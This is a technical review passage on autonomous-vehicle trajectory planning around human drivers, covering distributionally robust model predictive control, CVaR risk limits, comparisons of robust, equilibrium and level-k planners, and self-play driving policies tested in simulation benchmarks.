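*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, May 2026) uses the amount of data to calculate how wide the set of distributions should be. Model predictive control is receding-horizon planning with explicit constraints. In this paper, the human chooses at each step from a short list of decisions, such as braking or driving on through a crossing. The planner has a model of how the human's car moves under each decision, but it has to learn how likely each decision is. That likelihood depends on the positions and speeds of both cars, so the AV can change it by moving.

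The planner represents the possible futures as a scenario tree. The root is the present situation, and each node before the last step has one branch for each decision the human could make next. With two decisions and six one-second steps, the tree has 127 nodes and 64 endings. The planner chooses a separate control for each node before the last step, so the AV can cross in the branches where the human brakes and stop in the others. The steps are as long as one second because each added step roughly doubles the size of the tree.

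Without the robust part, the planner would minimise the average cost over the tree while keeping the probability of ever coming too close to the other car below 10%. Distributional robustness changes the probabilities on the branches:

1. The researchers collect n independent observations of a situation x and the decision y that followed, and fit a model p̂(y | x).
2. A result from learning theory limits how much worse this model predicts than the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most r = (BR/√n)(2 + √(2 ln(2/δ))), where B and R are limits on the size of the inputs and of the model's parameters.
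3. The excess error equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and fitted distributions, a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. So r also limits how far the fitted model is from the truth, on average over situations.
4. In a given situation, the planner admits every distribution whose KL divergence from p̂ is at most √r.
5. At each node, the planner uses the admitted distribution that makes the rest of the tree most costly. For the safety limit, it uses the one that makes violations most likely.

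Step 5 picks a new worst distribution at every node instead of one for the whole tree. Majumdar and Pavone give a reason to do this. A planner that applies CVaR once to the total cost can reject a plan now that it would accept one step later, no matter what happens in between. Nesting the calculation step by step avoids this inconsistency, although the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### What the guarantee covers

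Börve and colleagues prove that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least (1 − √r)(1 − δ). The table uses their formulas with BR = 18, as in their simulation, and δ = 0.05. The last column applies the result to the left turn, for a model that estimates an 80% chance of yielding.

| Observations | r | Guaranteed probability | Lowest chance of yielding the AV plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
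| 1,000 | 2.7 | None | Not defined |
| 1 million | 0.085 | 67% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 0.0027 | 90% | 66% |

The formula for the set requires r to be at most 1. With 1,000 observations, r exceeds 1 for every δ, so there is no guarantee. In the other two rows, the AV would creep.

Even a valid guarantee may not hold in the situations an AV steers itself into. The proof uses the average error over situations to limit how often the error can be much larger, so the guarantee covers only situations drawn at random from the same source as the data. The proof also assumes that the true decision rule belongs to the family of models being fitted.

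Börve and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the AV will respect the 10% limit and that the planner will always find a feasible plan. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2020) had proved both properties, as well as stability, for systems that switch between modes with unknown probabilities, in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control of Markovian Switching Systems*. According to Börve and colleagues, the framework that grew out of that work cannot handle models complex enough to describe interaction.

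### The road-crossing simulation

In the simulation, an AV and a human each approach a crossing from 15 metres away at 20 km/h. Börve and colleagues compared their planner with two others. One, a robust planner, ignores probabilities and must keep its distance in every branch of the tree. The other knows the true probabilities, which a real planner could not know. Each planner made a six-second plan without replanning, and the researchers calculated the results from the true probabilities.

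| Planner | Expected cost | AV crosses first | Safety distance violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 188.55 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust, 1,000 observations | 45.32 | 50.0% | About 0% |
| Distributionally robust, 1 million | 30.50 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust, 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.9% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true probabilities | 18.85 | 58.8% | 2.92% |

As the data increase, the planner behaves less like the robust planner and more like the one with perfect knowledge. The largest improvement comes at the first step, where the cost falls by 76% with almost no violations. Börve and colleagues infer that a few highly unlikely futures were making the robust planner too cautious. The 76% reduction is the clearest measurement so far of the over-caution described in the previous section, but the 1,000-observation planner that achieved it had no guarantee.

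The robust planner here is also more pessimistic than the robust response. It has to allow for a human who switches every second between braking and driving on, and it can't rule out any driver types because none of the planners in the comparison has lasting types. The human's next decision depends only on the cars' positions and speeds, so a driver who never yields looks like an ordinary driver who happens to keep choosing to proceed.

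Increasing the number of observations from a thousand to a billion cuts the cost by a further 46%, but part of that reduction comes from accepting more violations. A billion is about 80,000 times the number of games that Sarkar and Czarnecki extracted from their intersection in Waterloo. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is slow and suggest that their bounds may be too conservative.

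### Tail risk as a check while driving

Chakravarty and colleagues use CVaR as the run-time safeguard on their probing planner. The planner considers every combination of a driver's intent and a way of carrying it out that has a non-negligible probability. For each combination, it simulates 100 trajectories and averages the five highest costs, which is CVaR at α = 0.05. The AV may use only controls that keep this average below a preset threshold.

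Checking each combination separately, rather than all together, prevents the average from hiding the risk of an unlikely aggressive driver. However, the planner then blends the controls it found for each combination, weighted by probability, and the published algorithm does not apply the CVaR limit to the blend. If the safe control is to turn when the driver is cooperative and to stop when the driver is aggressive, the blend is a slow turn, which may be unsafe with either driver.

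The fixed threshold is a further weakness, since it is the same whether the AV has just met the driver or has watched them for five seconds. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, a follow-up from November, make it depend on the AV's uncertainty. They apply CVaR to the distance between the cars and require it to be at least

h + κV,

where h is a basic margin, V is the variance of the AV's estimate of how aggressive the driver is, and κ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The margin shrinks as the AV learns about the driver. It is a soft limit, which the planner can break at a penalty. The researchers tested four versions in merges and at intersections, with 2,880 simulated runs in all:

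| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

Adding the adaptive margin to a probing planner made it safer and faster. Compared with the fixed-margin planner, the full planner saved 2.3 seconds per manoeuvre but collided nearly twice as often. Whether the time saved justifies the extra collisions depends on how much a collision matters relative to a delay, which the table does not show.

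### Who chooses the caution parameter

Researchers currently choose α mostly by tuning it in simulation. Chakravarty and colleagues tried values between 0.05 and 0.2 and kept 0.05 because it performed best. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trained a driving policy for intersections and varied α from 0.1 to 1. Very small values made the car freeze, and a value of 1 led to more safety violations. The final choice was 0.25.

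The same paper's tests on dense unprotected left turns show a large trade-off between timeouts and violations, such as collisions. A version with a rigid safety filter timed out in 88.1% of runs and committed violations in 3.4%. When the filter relaxed as the policy became more confident, timeouts fell to 5.8% and violations rose to 7.9%.

Tuning α in simulation picks the value that suits the simulated drivers. With the left-turn payoffs and α = 0.05, the AV creeps only if more than 97% of drivers yield. That would work well in a simulator where 99% yield, but in a city where 90% yield, the AV would wait for everyone.

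In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) suggests that a regulator could write and rank the rules, with avoiding collisions at the top, and the designer would then give each rule a risk measure and an acceptable level of risk. An example shows how much this leaves to the designer. An AV travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement. If it keeps its speed, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone. If it slows gently, any impact would be less severe, but the chance rises to 1 in 100 because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

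If harm is measured as the square of the impact speed, keeping speed has an expected harm of 0.225 and a worst case of 225, while slowing has an expected harm of 1.75 and a worst case of 175. Keeping speed is therefore better on average, but slowing is better in the worst case, even though it makes a collision ten times as likely. The AV could also avoid the collision by braking to a stop or moving a metre out of its lane. If a 1 in 1,000 risk is acceptable, the best choice under the rulebook is still to keep speed. With any stricter limit, it is to stop or move over, depending on how much lane departure the designer tolerates. The regulator's ranking is the same in all these cases.

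Majumdar and Pavone imagine a certification agency that would choose the risk measure. As a precedent, they cite the Basel Committee's 2014 change to its guidelines, under which banks would assess market risk with CVaR instead of a simple cut-off. For cars, an agency could reasonably leave the width of a distributionally robust set to engineers, who can justify it from data. Driving data cannot settle α, because choosing it means deciding how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a rare crash, and the other driver bears part of both the delay and the risk.

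They also suggest learning the risk measure from how people behave. Wongpiromsarn cites preference data showing that people disagree about the best way to drive, so someone would still have to decide whose attitude the car should copy.

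## Robust, equilibrium and level-k planners in the same simulated scenarios

In 2021 Sarkar and colleagues ran robust, equilibrium and level-k planners through the same simulated situations, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison. They concluded that the robust response is effective and stable across drivers with different tolerance for risk, but the robust planner crashed most often in their simulations.

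### Three situations that often end in crashes

The researchers took three situations from the ten most frequent crash scenarios in a US government database.

| Scenario | Cars | Situation | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing an intersection | 3 | The light has just turned yellow. One car is in the intersection waiting to turn left, and two oncoming cars can speed through or stop. | The turning car gets out without a crash, and no car is stuck in the intersection. |
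| Merging before an intersection | 2 | A car that needs to turn left is in the wrong lane and wants to get in front of a car in the turn lane. | The car in the turn lane lets it in. |
| Pulling out of a parking space | 2 | A parked car wants to enter traffic as another car approaches from behind. | The parked car waits until the other has passed. |

The simulations compared five planners: the robust planner, the level-1 planner dLk(A), the two satisficing equilibria, and a quantal level-k planner that expects the other driver to follow maxmax. Each car had one of the five safety thresholds γ, from −1 (boldest) to 1 (most cautious). The simulations covered every combination of thresholds, 25 with two cars and 125 with three, from a range of approach speeds.

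### Mean success and spread

Let s_c be the share of runs that succeed with a particular combination of thresholds c, and let N be the number of combinations. The two measures are then

mean success rate M = (1/N) Σ s_c, and spread = √((1/N) Σ (s_c − M)²).

The spread is the standard deviation across combinations. Sarkar and colleagues added it because some combinations are easy. If a bold driver approaches fast and the parked driver is very cautious, almost any planner gets the desired result. A planner with a high mean and a low spread works about equally well whatever the drivers are like.

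A low spread is good only if the mean M is high, since a planner that always fails has a spread of zero. The spread can't exceed √(M(1 − M)), which it reaches when a planner always succeeds with some combinations and always fails with the rest.

Neither the mean nor the spread of success rates shows how a planner does with the worst combination, which is what worst-case planning is meant to protect against. Suppose one planner succeeds in 80% of runs with 24 of the 25 combinations and never with the last. Another succeeds in about 61% of runs with about half the combinations and 92% with the rest. Both have a mean of about 77% and a spread of about 16 points, but only the first always fails with some drivers.

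The mean also counts every combination equally, so two drivers with γ = −1 count as much as two moderate drivers, although the first pair is presumably much rarer on real roads.

### Which planners succeeded

Sarkar and colleagues plot the success rates without printing the values, so the results show the order of the planners better than their exact success rates. The robust and dLk(A) planners had higher mean success than the two equilibrium planners and the quantal level-k planner. Their success rates also had a low spread in the merge and parking scenarios.

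In the merge, one car has to push in and the other has to make room, while in the parking scenario the parked car has to hold back. A planner that always pushed in would do well in the merge and badly in the parking scenario, so the robust and dLk(A) planners must have been responding to the situation to some extent.

All the planners were inconsistent at clearing the intersection, and those with higher mean success also had a higher spread. They succeeded mostly when the left-turning car had a low safety threshold, while cars with a high threshold tended to get stuck. A planner that cleared the intersection only when the turning car had γ = −1 would have a mean of 20% and a spread of 40 points. If it also succeeded at γ = −0.5, the mean would be 40% and the spread 49 points. The mean and spread therefore rise together whenever success depends mainly on how bold the turning car is.

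This scenario is the closest to the left-turn example. The turning car's threshold, which is the caution setting an AV's designer would choose, apparently mattered more than whether the car reasoned about other drivers with an equilibrium, a fixed level or a list of types.

### Crashes in the merge

The researchers counted a crash when the gap between two cars fell to 0.1 metres or less. No planner crashed when clearing the intersection or pulling out of the parking space, but all the planners had crashes in the merge, where the cars start close together.

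| Planner | Crash rate | What it assumes about the other driver |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 5.3% | Any of the 25 types that fit the driver's moves so far |
| dLk(A), level 1 | 5.2% | An automaton that fits the driver's moves so far |
| Quantal level-k | 2.6% | A level-0 driver who follows maxmax |
| Maneuver-satisfied equilibrium | 2.2% | A driver whose threshold it knows |
| Safety-satisfied equilibrium | 0.7% | A driver whose threshold it knows |

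The robust planner crashed twice as often as the quantal level-k planner and more than seven times as often as the safety-satisfied equilibrium. These differences are large, but the crash rates are not predictions for real traffic, because the runs start in a dangerous position and include many reckless drivers.

The payoffs from the left-turn example give a rough way to weigh those crashes, with a completed merge worth 10, staying behind 0 and a crash −100. In 100 runs, the robust planner has 4.6 more crashes than the safety-satisfied equilibrium, a loss of 460 points. It would need 46 more successful merges per 100 runs to make up for them, or 27 more in the comparison with quantal level-k. Leads that large would be hard to achieve in the scenario where every planner had lower success rates. If a crash were worth −1,000, no lead in successful merges could make up for either difference.

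### How far the researchers' explanation goes

Sarkar and colleagues offer two reasons for the lower crash rates. The quantal level-k planner is conservative because it always best-responds to a maxmax driver, who pushes ahead. The equilibrium planners know the other driver's threshold, so they cannot misjudge it.

The first reason fits the left turn, where a level-1 AV that expects a maxmax human always waits. The second reason is plausible but incomplete, because both equilibrium planners had the same information and one still crashed three times as often as the other. The quantal level-k planner used a single fixed assumption about the other driver and did nearly as well as the maneuver-satisfied equilibrium, so a low crash rate doesn't require knowing the driver's type.

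Caution could account for much of the equilibrium planners' record too. Sarkar and colleagues note that in this merge, the merging car's best plan under most of the models is to wait. A planner that rarely tries to merge will rarely crash. If one planner attempts 10 merges in 100 runs and crashes in 7% of those merges, it crashes in 0.7% of runs. If another attempts 60 and crashes in 9% of them, it crashes in 5.4% of runs, although it is only slightly worse at judging a merge. To separate the effect of information from that of caution, we would need the number of crashes per attempted merge, or a second run in which the equilibrium planners had to infer the thresholds.

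Neither reason explains why a planner that guards against the worst type crashed at all. If the other driver's true type is on the list and the driver always acts according to it, observation never rules that type out. The robust planner should then have been guarding against the right driver in every run. Three features of the method could still produce crashes:

- The planner's own threshold can be low, which makes it reckless.
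- Equation 4 assumes that a driver of a given type will choose whichever possible action suits the planner best.
- The other car may be following a model that is not on the list.

The first explanation also applies to the other planners, so it can't account for the whole difference. The second fits the figures better, because dLk(A) makes the same optimistic assumption more broadly and crashed at nearly the same rate.

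The robust and dLk(A) planners were nearly indistinguishable throughout. On recorded traffic, the robust model matched 0 to 1.5 percentage points more games than dLk(A) across the four groups. The two planners should differ most at the start of an encounter, when many driver types are still possible and only the robust planner guards against the worst of them. The worst-case step evidently seldom changed the outcome. The experiment therefore supports updating the planner's view of the other driver, which both planners do, but gives little evidence for worst-case planning in particular.

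### Who drove the other cars

It is unclear from the description of the experiment which model controlled the other cars. Sarkar and colleagues write that they "evaluate the outcome of the game based on each model", which suggests that every car in a run followed the same model. If so, the robust planner met other robust planners, which are not among its 25 types. Two dLk(A) cars, each expecting the other to accommodate it, could also both go and collide.

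On the other reading, the simulated humans came from the robust planner's list of types. That would favour it, because no driver could behave in a way it hadn't allowed for. Neither arrangement includes an inattentive driver or one who misjudges speed.

A direct test of robustness would run each planner with each driver model and report every pairing separately. Köprülü and Yıldız ran a test of this kind for level-k drivers in their ramp merges. The 2021 experiment varied how much risk the drivers would accept, but there is no sign that it varied the drivers' reasoning independently of the planner.

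The results also depend on how success is defined. In the merge, a car that sensibly stays behind and takes a longer route counts as a failure, although that is what happened in the one real instance of this scenario in the Waterloo recordings. Sarkar adds in the 2022 thesis that the games have a fixed horizon, whereas a working planner would keep extending it as the car moves. If these games were as short as the ones on recorded traffic, each driver made only three decisions, which gave a robust planner little time to rule out any type of driver.

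### What level-k and equilibrium drivers do with the right of way

A companion study, *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021), compared two of these approaches by the behaviour they produce. It sorted strategies by whether a road user claims the right of way and whether they later change course. Each strategy is a sequence of waiting and proceeding, so software can label it automatically.

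| Moves | Road user with the right of way | Road user without it |
|---|---|---|
| Waits throughout | Unresponsive relinquishment | Unresponsive adherence |
| Proceeds throughout | Unresponsive adherence | Unresponsive violation |
| Waits, then proceeds | Responsive relinquishment | Responsive adherence |
| Proceeds, then waits | Responsive adherence | Responsive violation |

Adherence means following the right-of-way rule, whether by taking priority or by giving way as required. In the left-turn example, an AV that waits for every oncoming car shows unresponsive adherence. An AV that starts the turn and then stops because the human keeps coming shows responsive violation. The taxonomy also has labels for aggressive versions of these strategies and for people who resolve a conflict by taking a different path, such as a pedestrian walking behind a car.

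The simulations covered two conflicts at a New York City intersection. In one, a pedestrian with the right of way had just stepped onto a crosswalk as a car turned right. In the other, a right-turning car had priority over a left-turning car. There were 1,250 games of the first kind and 2,500 of the second, each with a decision every 1.3 seconds over 4 seconds and a small penalty for violating the right of way.

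They solved each game with two models, quantal level-k and an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the level-k model, with λ = 1, everyone was at level 1 and expected opponents to play maxmax. In the equilibrium, nobody could gain more than 0.1 by changing strategy at any point in the game. Road users knew each other's types in both models.

The lawful outcome occurred at different rates in the two models. The pedestrian crossed while the car waited in about 30% of the level-k games, where it was the most common result, but in fewer than 10% of the equilibrium games. The left-turning car more often pushed through in the equilibrium games, while the car with priority started and then stopped for it. An AV will therefore predict different behaviour from the same pedestrian depending on which model it plans with.

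With both models, the pedestrian and the car frequently waited for each other, even though each knew the other's type.

Under both models, most strategies for road users with the right of way were unresponsive to the other party. The simulation included no distracted people, so Sarkar and colleagues infer that ignoring the other party can be the best choice. A driver who keeps a steady speed may therefore have seen the AV. Drivers who claimed their priority and then backed down when challenged most often had a moderate tolerance for risk, while more cautious drivers never claimed it and bolder ones didn't back down. An AV could use this pattern to estimate a driver's type, if real drivers follow it.

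The study measured which strategies the models generate rather than which are safer, and it did not include a robust planner. It is useful here mainly because the level-k and equilibrium drivers had equal information and still behaved differently, which is further reason to doubt that information alone explains the crash rates in the merge.

### Comparisons since 2021

Later work has mostly compared kinds of equilibrium with one another. Lin and Tian wrote in 2025 that no systematic review had yet compared game-based driving methods across scenarios.

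*Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) adds some robustness to equilibrium planning. Its planner computes several equilibria for a merge, including ones in which the AV leads and ones in which it follows. It then makes a contingency plan whose shared first part must be safe whichever equilibrium the other driver is playing. This protects the AV against choosing the wrong equilibrium, but not against a driver who isn't playing any of the computed equilibria.

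The most physical comparison is by Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*. They put Nash and Stackelberg controllers on one-tenth-scale cars crossing an intersection:

| Controllers | Starting positions | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Nash and Nash | Equal | Both stopped and stayed stopped |
| Nash and Nash | One car closer | One passed, then the other |
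| Leader and follower | Equal | The leader passed first |
| Leader and leader | Equal | Collided |
| Follower and follower | Equal | Both stopped |

Two Stackelberg planners that both think they are leading will crash, as the left-turn example predicts. When Kataria and colleagues tested this pairing, the real cars collided and the simulated cars probably did too. Their table gives the smallest distance between the centres of the simulated cars as 0.023 metres, and cars of that size would overlap at that distance. They report that the simulated run was safe because one car yielded, and they attribute the difference to noisy sensing on the real cars.

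The tests also included cars that did not play the game. When the other car held a constant speed, the AV yielded under both Nash and Stackelberg control, even as the Stackelberg leader. When the other car approached and then braked in the hardware tests, the AV went only as leader, and stayed stopped under Nash control and as follower. Staying safe around a driver who doesn't respond was easier than getting the AV to go when it could.

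Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, isolated the contribution of equilibrium reasoning by fitting three versions of a human driver model, with the same costs and solver, to 819 vehicles recorded in Washington, D.C. In the Nash version, each driver responds to the others' plans. In the independent version, each driver reacts to fixed forecasts of the others, and in the cooperative version, the drivers minimise their total cost.

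In a ten-fold cross-validation, the Nash version predicted positions 0.33 metres more accurately than the independent version and 0.32 metres more accurately than the cooperative version, given only each vehicle's route. Its average error on a separate set of 96 vehicles was 7.42 metres. Modelling mutual response helped, but the improvement was small compared with the remaining error.

The choice of weights had a far larger effect on safety. Collisions occurred in 43% of simulated conflicts that were tighter than any in the recordings. Without changing the solution concept, Khakpour and colleagues reduced that to zero by resetting two weights in the drivers' costs, those for avoiding predicted conflicts and for steering effort, and making the penalty for contact much stiffer. Both weights are hard to estimate from the recordings. The recorded drivers rarely came close enough to each other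 for the conflict weight to matter, and in the model a separate penalty for leaving the lane largely fixes a car's path, whatever its steering weight.

Fixed settings may matter as much in the 2021 merge. Its crash rates depend on how the planners reason, how the safety score falls as two cars approach each other, and the thresholds at which drivers stop caring about that score. Sarkar and colleagues varied the thresholds but used the same safety score throughout, so a different score might change the gaps between the planners or even their ranking.

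## Driving policies trained against a population of simulated drivers

Most of the planners so far compute a response while driving, using a model of the other driver that was written by hand or fitted to recordings. Researchers can instead train a neural network in simulated traffic until it drives well, then let it choose steering and acceleration directly. The policy's built-in assumptions about other drivers depend on the traffic it trained in.

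Albaba and Yildiz trained each level of their level-k drivers among simulated copies of the level below. In self-play, every car in the simulation runs the policy being trained. Nobody has to write a model of the other drivers, and the traffic improves along with the learner. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the interactions get harder without anyone designing them.

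### Why self-play resembles a search for one equilibrium

Let J(π, π′) be the average total reward of a driver who follows policy π while everyone else follows π′. Self-play adjusts π to raise J(π, π′), copies the new π into all the other cars, and repeats. If training settles on a policy π*, then

J(π*, π*) ≥ J(π, π*) for every policy π that training could have moved to.

This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium in which every driver uses the same strategy. A self-play policy therefore resembles an equilibrium planner that settled on one equilibrium during training, and human drivers may be playing a different one.

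In a two-player game like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well against any opponent as against an equilibrium one. This guarantee does not extend to driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes driving as a game of mixed motives, in which drivers have their own destinations but must also coordinate. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

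On the left turn, chance can decide which convention a population learns. Suppose that, without Creep, the turning car starts training by going half the time (g = 0.5) and the oncoming car by yielding half the time (y = 0.5). Going scores the turning car 110y − 100 points more than waiting, which is −45. Yielding scores the oncoming car 110g − 10 points more than proceeding, which is 45. If training changes each probability in proportion to these differences, g falls and y rises until g = 1/11 and y = 10/11, where both differences are zero.

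That balance is unstable. If noise leaves g slightly above 1/11, yielding becomes the better choice for the oncoming car, so y rises, which makes going more attractive to the turning car, and g rises further. The population ends up with turning cars that always go first. If g is slightly below 1/11, they end up always waiting. Both populations drive without crashing, but a turning car that learned to go first will collide with an oncoming driver who learned to proceed. A real policy can still brake when it sees the other car coming, which makes the failure less severe, but it learned what to expect of an approaching car only from copies of itself.

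Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested a self-play driving policy in 63 scenes at a junction. One car approaches on the main road and another on a side road, behind a line where it should give way. The two would collide if neither changed speed. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene, so the copies were not coordinating by right of way. On a real side road, an AV with this policy could pull out in front of a human who rightly expects it to wait.

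### Reward conditioning

Reward conditioning lets one network produce many kinds of driver in the same training traffic. The reward is a weighted sum of terms such as reaching goals, avoiding collisions and comfort, and each car draws its own weights c at random from a distribution p(c) at the start of an episode. The network receives c along with the car's observation o, so it learns a policy π(a | o, c) that can drive timidly with one set of weights and recklessly with another. No car can see another's weights, so each has to drive among cars whose styles it doesn't know.

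This is a Bayesian game in which each driver knows their own type c and p(c) is the common prior. If training converges, the result is roughly a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Like an expected-payoff planner, the policy is trained for average performance over the driver types in the designers' distribution p(c), not for performance against the worst type. A type that is rare under p(c) therefore has little influence on the policy.

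Changing the reward weights changes the simulated drivers' preferences much more than their expectations of other drivers. All the driving styles come from one network trained in one population, so they probably share its conventions about who goes first. A reckless driver gives less weight to avoiding a crash than a cautious one, but neither has learned outside that population to expect, for example, that robotaxis always brake.

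Sisask and colleagues checked that the weights change how the cars drive. Each car's collision weight was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the cars had a weight below 0.1. Only 19% of pairs should include such a car, so these pairs collided about four times as often as the rest. The weight for staying on the road had much less effect. Cars with weights below 0.25 left the road more often, but the other three quarters of the range all produced the same behaviour, so a wide range of weights can give a fairly narrow range of drivers.

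### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) is the most impressive demonstration of reward conditioning. It trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator built for the purpose, without using any human driving data. Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one network with 6 million parameters controls them all, from pedestrians to lorries. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million km, that is less than $8,000.

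The reward has nine terms, most with random weights. For example, the penalty for a collision is α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash subtracts between 1 and 4 points, depending on the driver, while reaching a goal adds 1. Some of the resulting drivers run red lights, and a very small number drive against the traffic.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added flawed drivers to the population. Up to 5% of road users sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard at random moments. The policy did not learn from these drivers' own experience, so it never learned to drive like them, but every other car had to cope with them. Adding them widened the population in a way that reward conditioning can't, because no choice of reward weights would produce such drivers.

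They tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without any further training.

| Benchmark | Other cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Rule-based, with scripted hazards | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan (Val14 scenes) | IDM, following the lane centre | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, following recorded paths | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

In nuPlan and Waymax, recordings of real traffic set the starting positions, and in Waymax the paths too. IDM controls how the other cars speed up and slow down, so the tests include no human decisions to yield or proceed, although the paper describes the results as driving among recorded human drivers. The results show that a policy trained without IDM or real maps can handle IDM traffic on real maps, which is a substantial achievement, but they don't show how it would drive among people.

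The researchers examined all 187 collisions in the 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In 78 of the others, the AV was already in a collision when the scene began, typically with a pedestrian. In the remaining 104, an IDM car caused an unavoidable collision, for example by swerving into the AV.

The policy drove 3 million km between incidents when every other car was a copy of it, all the cars were set to drive carefully, and there was less random disturbance than in training. This result measures how well the copies coordinate, so it is weak evidence of how well the policy would drive among other kinds of driver.

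The policy also has no memory. It receives other cars' positions and speeds but not their accelerations, so it can't tell an oncoming driver who has just slowed to 25 mph from one who has been driving at 25 mph all along. For a planner that updates its beliefs, that slowing is the main evidence that the driver will yield.

### Why a smaller version fell short

Sisask and colleagues used much of Gigaflow's approach in 2026, aiming eventually to put the policy on the road in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a map of the city with an open simulator called PufferDrive. Their two policies had about 600,000 parameters each and drove 57 and 630 simulated years. On three sets of CARLA routes, they scored 17 to 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, the better of the two collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

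The researchers then watched recordings of the failures, which is what makes the study useful. They traced the low scores to several causes:

- **Red lights.** Of 110 violations, about 84% came from a mismatch between the rule in training and the rule in CARLA. In the rest, the policy had found a loophole. The red line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane.
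- **Stop signs.** Nothing in the reward encouraged stopping at them. In 62% of the 117 violations, there was no car to give way to, but in 14% the policy failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.
- **Reliance on cooperation.** When the policy overtook a car and met oncoming traffic, both cars would brake and then stay put, because the CARLA car did nothing to resolve the deadlock.

On the CARLA routes, the better policy hit other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow's did. Most of its shortfall came from breaking rules, leaving its route and getting stuck. The first two failures follow directly from the reward, so more varied traffic would not have corrected them. Getting stuck is what one would expect of a policy trained only with copies of itself.

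Scale may explain much of the remaining gap, since the Gigaflow network was ten times larger and drove for far longer. Sisask and colleagues suggest larger models and longer training as one way to improve, although model size made little difference in their early experiments. Gigaflow also had an advantage on CARLA because it trained on distorted versions of CARLA's maps.

### Eight kinds of traffic

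BehaviorBench tests what happens when a policy meets unfamiliar drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, took the 1,000 most interactive scenes they could find in Waymo's recordings, such as unprotected turns, merges and blocked lanes. In each scene, the planner under test drives one car and a single traffic model usually drives the rest. The benchmark repeats every scene with eight kinds of traffic:

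- IDM
- copies of a self-play policy that trained with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road
- SMART, a network that imitates recorded driving
- replayed recordings
- aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, all from one reward-conditioned network
- a mixture of those three styles

A run scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it gets up to 100 points for comfort and for staying aligned with the lane and centred in it. The table shows results for the simple self-play policy, the rule-based planner PDM, and a hybrid of the two. The collision and goal rates seem to come from a single training run, because the scores reported with them are slightly higher than the three-run averages shown.

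| Traffic | Self-play score | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: goal reached | PDM score | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own kind | 59 | 0.5% | 97% | 29 | 74 |
| SMART | 47 | 4.6% | 82% | 30 | 63 |
| Aggressive | 46 | 3.6% | 79% | 21 | 53 |
| IDM | 45 | 4.0% | 80% | 24 | 57 |
| Normal | 43 | 5.0% | 74% | 14 | 47 |
| Mixture | 43 | 5.0% | 73% | 13 | 45 |
| Cautious | 40 | 5.1% | 70% | 8 | 39 |
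| Replayed | 37 | 21.2% | 64% | 21 | 52 |

Among copies of itself, the self-play policy almost always reaches its destination and almost never causes a crash. It still scores only 59 because its ride is uncomfortable and it wanders in its lane. In any other traffic, it causes at least seven times as many collisions. Köprülü and Yıldız similarly found that their level-k drivers were safest around the drivers they had trained with.

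More training of the same kind does not help. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy repeatedly during training, up to 100 billion steps. Its rate of at-fault collisions with copies of itself stayed near zero, while its rate with IDM cars stayed about ten times higher and showed no steady improvement. The gap was wider with a more detailed reward. IDM drivers are very predictable, so they are not a severe test. The policy collides with them because it has learned to rely on reactions that IDM cars don't have.

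### Why cautious traffic is so hard

Cautious drivers produced the lowest score for four of the five planners in the benchmark, and the second lowest for the self-play policy. They receive a penalty for exceeding 10 m/s, and another when they would reach the car in front in less than 8 seconds at the two cars' current speeds. They hold back at junctions, and in one scene a cautious car stayed at the entrance until the scene ended, while the recorded human had driven straight across.

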